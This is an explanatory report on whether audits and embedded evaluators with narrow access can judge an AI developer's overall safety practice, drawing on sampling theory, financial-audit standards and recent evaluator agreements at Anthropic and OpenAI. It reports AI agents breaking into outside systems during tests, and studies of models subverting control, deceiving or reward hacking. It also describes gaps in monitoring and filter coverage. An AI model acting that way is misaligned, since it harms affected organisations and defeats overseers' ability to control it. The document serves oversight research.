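# Can audits or embedded observers with narrow access judge an organisation's overall safety practice?

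## What does it mean to judge a whole organisation from a narrow position?

Several companies that develop advanced AI systems now let outsiders check how safely they work. Some carry out audits, which are independent checks of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Others are embedded observers, who work inside the company for a period with some of the access its staff have. Most see only part of the company, perhaps one team, one product or one training run (the long computation that produces a model), but investors, regulators and the public want to know about all of it. Accountants, nuclear inspectors and war reporters have faced the same problem, and their experience helps to determine when a part can represent the whole.

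In a hypothetical case, an observer spends three months with one team at an AI developer. The team tests each new model before colleagues may use it, records what went wrong, and twice holds a model back after a failed test. The observer describes all this accurately, and a newspaper then reports that the company is safe.

The headline extends the observer's finding about one team over three months to every team at all times. To justify that, somebody has to show that the other teams work much like the observed one, and nobody did. It could be justified, for example, if the observer had picked this team and enough others at random from a complete list, or if every team had to bring its models before the same release board and the observer had watched the board at work. Without a reason of this sort, the headline may still be true, but three months with one team do not support it.

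METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warns in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be considered an audit of either model. The work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and nobody formally expected it to inform deployment decisions.

### Evaluation, audit and embedded observation

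Part of the confusion comes from using one word, "evaluation", for three activities that examine different things.

| Activity | What it looks at | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A model's responses to chosen questions or scenarios | What the model can do, or tends to do, under the tested conditions |
| Audit | Claims or practices, held against stated criteria | Whether the claims are true, or the practices meet the criteria, within a stated scope |
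| Embedded observation | Work as it happens, from a place inside | How the people and systems within view behaved during the stay |

Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from such results beyond the settings tested. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that results for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, may also fail to hold at a different level of scope. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which agent tools unexpectedly made software tasks take longer. Anyone judging a company by its model evaluations therefore has to consider how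 far those results generalise even for the model itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of AI developers that would verify particular claims the company makes and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, the auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate (the check a model must pass before release) for "this deployment". Because of that wording, the conclusion does not extend to the company's next deployment.

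An embedded observer works inside an organisation and may use different methods, such as running model evaluations, conducting an audit, or watching and writing. AI companies speak of "embedded evaluators". In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. From this position, Anthropic maintains, they "can assess how a company operates", which is a claim about the whole company. Evaluators working inside the company can gather better evidence for such a claim, but they still observe from only one position within it.

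### Safety practice, and what a conclusion covers

Safety practice here means what people and systems do, while a written policy is evidence of what the company intends. If a policy requires a monitor on every agent that can reach the internet, the practice is how many of those agents had a monitor running last month and what the engineer on duty did when a monitor raised an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives similar examples, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments, and argues that many risks depend on such procedures, controls and norms as much as on the model.

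Brundage and colleagues expect an audit of a few weeks, which relies on what the company tells the auditors, to miss gaps between documentation and practice. They think an audit that gathers direct evidence over months could find such gaps, but only in the areas it examines.

Choosing which areas to examine is a sampling problem, and this report uses three terms from that field throughout. The *target population* is everything the conclusion covers. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the observer draws units to examine. The *sample* is the set of units the observer examines.

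Suppose the developer in the newspaper story has 40 teams. Four of them let agents reach the internet with no monitor running, which is a serious deficiency, and the other 36 work carefully. This example is invented, and later calculations use it again. The newspaper's target population is all 40 teams, and its sample is one team. The frame depends on how the observer came to be with that team. If the company offered a single team, the frame had one entry. If the observer chose from a staff directory that left out three small research teams, the frame had 37 entries, and the observer could not have chosen any of the missing three, however carefully they chose.

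In practice, the list an assessor samples from can leave things out. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer rarely has only one model. It has intermediate versions, research models that are never released, preview builds for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders may not know about the internal uses unless someone tells them. The list also has to match the conclusion, so a conclusion about training runs needs a list of training runs rather than teams.

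If the observer had the full list and drew one team at random, the chance of drawing a careful team would be 36 in 40, or 90 per cent. At a developer with no deficient teams, it would be 100 per cent. A reader who initially thought the developer equally likely to be flawed or flawless should therefore, after a good report on one team, still give a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent, that it is flawed. Three months of observation would have lowered that probability by only three percentage points. This assumes the observer was certain to notice any deficiency in the team; if the observer might have missed one, the change would be smaller.

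### Five ways in which access can be narrow

The observer in the story did not have access to every team. Access can also be limited to certain subjects, times, types of evidence, or interviewees.

An evaluation can have a narrow subject even when the evaluator has wide access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Even a good review of that chapter would not assess whether the company guards its models against theft. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, but its evaluations address only loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

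An observer on a short visit has few chances to see a rare lapse, and the findings can soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The timing of the visit also matters. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

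Access can also be narrow in the type of evidence it covers. Reuters reports that METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal systems roughly as the company's own risk assessors do, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The same access can be enough for one question and too little for another, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger network mattered more than seeing the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for another, seeing the internals was decisive. These were audits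 of models, most of them small classifiers built for the experiment, so the results can't be used to work out how many staff interviews would make up for documents an auditor cannot see.

Interviews matter because much of what people do at work leaves no record. Someone who hears only from the head of a team learns how the head believes the team works. According to Reuters, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy is important because an engineer has good reason to say little when their manager is in the room.

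Several of these limits often apply together. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. For example, Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

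Access can be narrow but deep. In an organisation with 40 teams, an observer could read every message, log and test result from one team for a year and know that team better than its own director does, but would still have seen only one team. Reading more of that team's records wouldn't show the observer how the other 39 work.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a version of this worry about the six METR employees at Anthropic. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that they would see "one slice of one company's output". He added that in security audits of large environments, the areas that auditors had no time to reach become "sampling error dressed up as assurance". This is a practitioner's plausible hunch, but he gives no evidence of how much six people can cover. The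 term "sampling error" is also slightly inaccurate and understates the problem. Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the list it came from, and its likely size can be calculated. The areas that auditors had no time to reach were not left out by a random draw, so no formula gives the size of the error they cause.

### The abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call the newspaper's mistake an *abstraction error*, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to assess the whole system or organisation. An audit can lead readers into this error even if all its findings are correct.

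They expect such errors at AI developers because risk there arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. Even if a model refuses dangerous requests and the company filters what users send it, a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a badly guarded machine can run it without the filters. Records of the company's hardware use may also reveal a large, unannounced training run. Governance covers who is responsible for what and how the company makes decisions. Understanding it helps an auditor judge the other evidence, because a document is more useful to a reader who knows who wrote it and under what incentives. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise lists, as a benefit of internal audit, that its scope can include models, systems and governance.

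Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make this error. In *portfolio blindness*, auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. *Configuration drift* happens when the company changes a filter, tool or setting after the check, so the finding describes a system no longer in use. A *boundary mismatch* arises when a company protects its public product well but its training infrastructure poorly. Lastly, components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined.

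Visiting more teams helps against portfolio blindness, and returning later helps against drift. A boundary mismatch makes the average across teams a poor guide. If 36 of 40 teams are careful but one of the other four guards the model weights, that team may determine how safe the company is.

The case for looking at the whole company rests more on mechanisms like these than on a count of audits that went wrong, and doing so is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and continuous access several million dollars a year. They also allow that an audit of one system can represent the company if the company does almost nothing else. Their own proposal still relies partly on generalising from samples. At the second of their four levels of assurance, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers,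 auditors still "assume sampled areas are representative". They ask that a report list the assumptions under which its findings can represent the company, so that readers can see where the auditors generalise from the part they examined to the whole.

The unsafe assembly is the hardest of the four to catch by sampling teams. Suppose one of the 36 careful teams builds an agent and relies on another careful team's monitor to catch misuse. The second team designed the monitor for short conversations and tested it well for them, but the agent works alone for days. An observer in either team would find careful work. Forty observers, one in each team, would catch the 4 teams that let agents run unmonitored but could still miss this fault, because it lies in how the two teams' work fits together.

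## What access do outside observers have at AI developers today?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but on very different terms. METR, which has agreements with both, has staff who can use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

Earlier tests by outsiders were often rushed. For example, NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, but got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A stay of several weeks or months is a large improvement, even with restrictions.

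### From pledge to contract

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

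Later that month President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Each company pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess its safety practices, a broader subject than the behaviour of its models. But the signatories did not set out how to conduct these reviews, Reuters reports, so each company could decide how much of its practice to show the reviewer.

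Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to systems, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

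Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR says its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations.

If a design change made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might detect the effect in its tests but be unable to look for the cause, because of the ban on seeing model architecture. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

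METR's terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

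SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is still reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. For now, Anthropic must approve SecureBio's reviews before they are published, so readers of a favourable review cannot tell whether the company would also have approved an unfavourable one.

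### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in mid-September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Its planned tasks include model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. NPR reported at the time that the Accenture evaluators would have employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

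Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Because Accenture helps other firms adopt Anthropic's tools, it has a commercial reason not to report that Anthropic is careless. Evaluators argued in their open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

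The critics are arguing about incentives, and they do not cite any case in which the business relationship changed a finding. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical.

Nonprofit evaluators have ties to the companies too. METR discloses that it works with unreleased models and gets some of its computing power for free, and that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It otherwise takes no payment from them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at these companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone expert enough to do this work has probably encountered the people being assessed.

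### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for agreeing the scope, talking to employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Assessors can receive source code, training data, technical documents, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on what each evaluation needs. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

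Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

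METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In such a run, a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges, in a footnote quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

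In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce describes its plans for a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations for models that have gone through post-training, the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour. It aims to find out how well these evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. If OpenAI uses the same evaluations for many models, a flaw in them would affect all of those models, so the review could support a broader conclusion than a study of one training run.

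Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the work is mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

The table compares the four agreements. A dash marks a term that press accounts leave out.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Access to OpenAI's staff | Publication | Outside the scope |
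|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models attempt subversion, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Risks other than subversion, such as misuse by customers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | – | – | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Other training runs; the broad survey METR proposed |
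| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Pre-approved researchers | Public findings, without results on models used only inside OpenAI | How evaluation results affect release decisions |
| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | – | – | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Company procedures and decisions |

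Transluce and OpenAI plan a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then get broader access to models and learn how evaluation results inform the decision to release a model.

All four assessments cover alignment and the safeguards around it, during training and internal use. Even if every report were favourable, readers would not know how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft, or whether managers override a failed test when a launch is close. In the same month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control and an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety. None of the four assessors has the task of examining this allegation about the whole organisation.

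### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Critics found the agreements much narrower than Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues.

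Interviews and internal messages can reveal problems that an assessor had not thought to ask about. An assessor with an agreed set of documents can check, for example, whether a monitor flagged a certain action. But if engineers had complained for weeks that they were ignoring that monitor's alarms, the complaint would more likely appear in a chat than in the documentation. Von Arx similarly said of interviews that employees "help you find your blind spots".

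Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or the protection of intellectual property. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's account of the interview restrictions matches NPR's.

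Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues often switch off a monitor to save time. Apollo could publish this if it found the gaps in the monitoring records. If there were no records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

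The rule protects the company from published rumours, and a careful assessor would want to corroborate such a story anyway. But it mainly restricts reporting on informal practice, the part of safety work least likely to leave records.

Thezvi also concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, partly because of the subjects chosen. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Thezvi regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Thezvi still welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the investigations valuable. Nathan Calvin, quoted in the newsletter, considered the projects reasonable if they were a first step towards something broader.

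OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

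The field lacks an agreed standard for embedding, and starting with short pilots is a reasonable way to develop one. But Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier without such a standard, and the lack of one does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if OpenAI was not ready to provide it. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked with outside evaluators there, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. The planned second stay for Transluce is some evidence for OpenAI's view that access will grow, though so far it is only an intention.

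### Control over publication

In October, before Anthropic or OpenAI had settled its terms, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters anonymously that the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, a few weeks after both had endorsed independent publication. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened by 8 October.

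The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. This fits the tiers it announced days later. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

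The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a company can influence a report without a veto. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redacted material, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting and editing.

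Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, thinks this kind of pressure comes from the arrangement itself. She told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". A right to publish protects a single report, but the evaluator still needs the company's agreement to return the next year.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

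OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute that followed.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,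 which he denies. In a joint letter, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but gave no details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors, whose contracts it was then finalising.

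Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The researchers may have broken a legitimate rule, since a company with valuable secrets needs limits on what its staff share. Or OpenAI may have used such a rule against people whose views had become inconvenient. Both explanations could be partly true.

What the remaining staff believe may matter as much to an embedded observer as what happened. Wang wrote that the message to those staff was that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Engineers who think this is likely have a reason to avoid assessors, or to tell them only what is already in the documents, even if they are wrong. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the dismissals changed what employees are willing to say.

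### What the law requires

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and developers still have only limited legal duties to bring in outsiders. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, deals mainly with disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that includes how it uses third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require it to commission an audit, so a developer can comply without letting an outsider examine the whole company.

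Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. If a law didn't specify this, a developer could comply with a review of one training run.

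## Which safety practices can be judged from one place, and which cannot?

A review of one training run reveals more about some of a developer's practices than others. An observer who sits in on the meetings of a single release board can learn a lot about how the company decides to release models, but very little about whether engineers in another building speak up when a test result looks wrong.

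### Organisation-wide controls

An organisation-wide control is a single safety measure that applies to every team. Suppose a developer has one release board, which must approve each model before anyone outside the team that built it can use it. Over three months of meetings, an observer can see what evidence the members read, how they respond to a failed test, and whether they ever refuse a release. Because there is only one board, the observer doesn't have to assume that others work the same way.

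Financial auditors have detailed rules for relying on controls like this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, auditors start with these "entity-level controls" and then work down to particular accounts. The more precise the control, the more further testing they can skip. Managers' attitudes matter, but they affect the chance of an accounting error only indirectly. Controls that monitor other controls may let the auditor test less at lower levels. If an entity-level control is precise enough to prevent or catch the error on its own, the auditor doesn't have to test any other control for that risk.

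A release board could be precise in this sense if it reran the important safety tests on every model. It could not be if it read only a one-page summary from each team, because it would depend on the summaries being right. The observer would then have to find out how the teams write them.

Even a precise control protects only the models that pass through it, and an observer in the boardroom sees only those models. To find models that bypassed the control, the observer needs a separate list, such as the records of the servers that run the company's models. If the servers ran 30 new models last quarter and the board approved 27 of them, three reached users without the board's approval.

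Auditors face the same problem in companies with many locations. For lower-risk locations, the PCAOB lets them first consider whether entity-level controls provide enough evidence, including controls meant to ensure "that appropriate controls exist throughout the organization". If a location has a specific risk of a material misstatement, an error big enough to matter to investors, auditors should test the controls over that risk. By the same reasoning, an observer could perhaps rely on the release board for a team that builds a spelling tool, but should look directly at the team that guards the model weights.

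In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards had not covered part of its work. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with building biological weapons, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the disclosure.

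An observer who tested the classifiers on the public product during those eleven months could have found them working well, but would have been wrong to conclude that they covered everything. Even wide access might not have revealed the fault. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, but here the company did not know about the fault either. To find it, someone had to look for channels without a filter.

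Software can make an organisation-wide control easier to verify. A fully automated control does not break down through human error, so the PCAOB allows auditors to test it once and rely on it in later years if they verify that it has not changed and that the company has effective controls over program changes. The control may also depend on tables and settings that do change. Even so, a deployment system that blocks unapproved models is easier to judge from one place than a committee is, as long as the observer checks which deployment routes go through it.

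A control can also cover every model and still miss the problem. After its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An observer could have correctly confirmed that every model went through the earlier audit without knowing that the audit could miss such behaviour.

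### Copied procedures

A company may instead give every team the same checklist. The 40 teams still carry it out separately, so an observer in one team is much better placed to judge the checklist's design than how the other teams use it.

Auditors distinguish between flaws in a control's design and flaws in its operation. Under the PCAOB's definitions, a control has a design deficiency if it would miss its objective even when people followed it exactly. It has an operating deficiency if the design is sound but people don't carry it out as intended, or lack the authority or competence to do so. If a safety checklist doesn't ask whether an agent can reach the internet, all 40 teams can complete it perfectly and overlook the same danger. An observer who has confirmed that every team uses the same version can find this fault by reading the checklist once. But one team may run every test on the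 list while another ticks the boxes without running them, and an observer in the first team won't see what the second is doing.

Judging how even one team carries out the checklist takes more than asking its members. The PCAOB ranks four methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. To perform the control again, an observer could repeat the checks on a model the team has already approved.

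The same procedures can also apply at organisations outside the company. In August 2026, after the break-ins, Anthropic said it would introduce new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anyone with a copy of the rules can judge whether they would have prevented the earlier incidents, but finding out whether testers follow them means checking each one.

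### Local habits

Some safety practices develop within a team and aren't part of any company procedure. When a test result looks too good, an engineer may say so at the weekly meeting or keep quiet because the last person who spoke up annoyed the manager. An observer who stays with the team for months can learn more about this than any document would show, by noting how often people raise doubts and what happens to those who do.

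Neighbouring teams may have different managers and habits, and there may be no records to compare. The PCAOB requires auditors to assess whether a company's top managers promote integrity and effective control, but accepts that there may be no written evidence of their "philosophy and operating style".

Companies try to influence these habits centrally. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can easily confirm that everyone received this message, but it has to talk to people team by team to learn whether they act on it. The number of teams it would need to visit depends on how much the teams differ, which researchers have measured in other kinds of organisation.

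### Handovers between teams

A company's response to an incident usually involves several teams. One team notices that an agent has accessed a system it should not have, another decides how serious this is, and a third fixes the fault that allowed it. An observer in the team that files the reports sees them go out, and an observer in the team that fixes faults sees only the ones that arrive, so neither will notice a report that got lost in between.

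Many safety measures at AI developers depend on such coordination. Anthropic expects many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to need large company-wide efforts, with many departments working together.

Auditors use walkthroughs to examine work that passes through many hands. They follow a single transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, they ask the people involved what the procedure requires of them. The PCAOB says these questions, combined with the rest of the walkthrough, help auditors find points where a necessary control is missing or badly designed.

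An observer at an AI developer could do the same with one incident report by speaking to the engineer who filed it, finding out who received it and what that person decided, and checking that the promised fix is in place. This requires a little access to several teams, which an observer with complete access to one team may not have. For example, Apollo Research could follow a report at OpenAI freely only until the report reached someone who wasn't on the list of approved employees.

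One completed walkthrough shows that a report can get through and may expose a missing step that would affect every report, but it does not show how often reports get through in a busy week.

Handovers between organisations are even harder to observe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment let the models reach the internet. An observer at Anthropic could have confirmed that the company had good reason to switch off the safeguards and still missed the open connection, because it was in the third party's system.

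### What one counterexample can refute

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every training run. An observer who finds one unmonitored run has shown that the claim is false, but finding one run with an excellent monitor doesn't show that the claim is true, because other runs may have none. The philosopher Karl Popper's example was the claim that all swans are white, which can't be proved by any number of white swans, though a single black one refutes it.

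Similarly, the PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. To conclude that a control works, the auditor has to test it directly, even if nobody has found any errors in the accounts.

An observer who followed the same rule would not rely on a clean incident log. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says that, by the company's account, its earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An observer who read the log in June would have found no record of the April incident.

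How much a single failure disproves depends on the claim. One unmonitored run disproves "we monitor every training run", but the developer could still be right that it monitors its runs reliably. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails to operate as prescribed. The observer also has to check that the claim covers the run, since the developer may count a two-hour experiment as a test rather than a training run.

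One failure does not establish that failures are common, and how strongly it suggests this depends on how the observer found it. Suppose a reader thinks that either one or 20 of a developer's 40 teams let agents reach the internet unmonitored, and considers the two equally likely. An observer picks one team at random and finds that it does so. The chance of this was 1 in 40 if only one team does, and 20 in 40 if 20 teams do. The reader should now put the probability that 20 teams do at 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent.

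If a worried engineer had instead told the observer where to look, and would have done so at either company, the discovery would be equally likely at both, so the reader's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Observers often find problems through tips, which are valuable for showing that a failure exists but are poor evidence of how often it happens.

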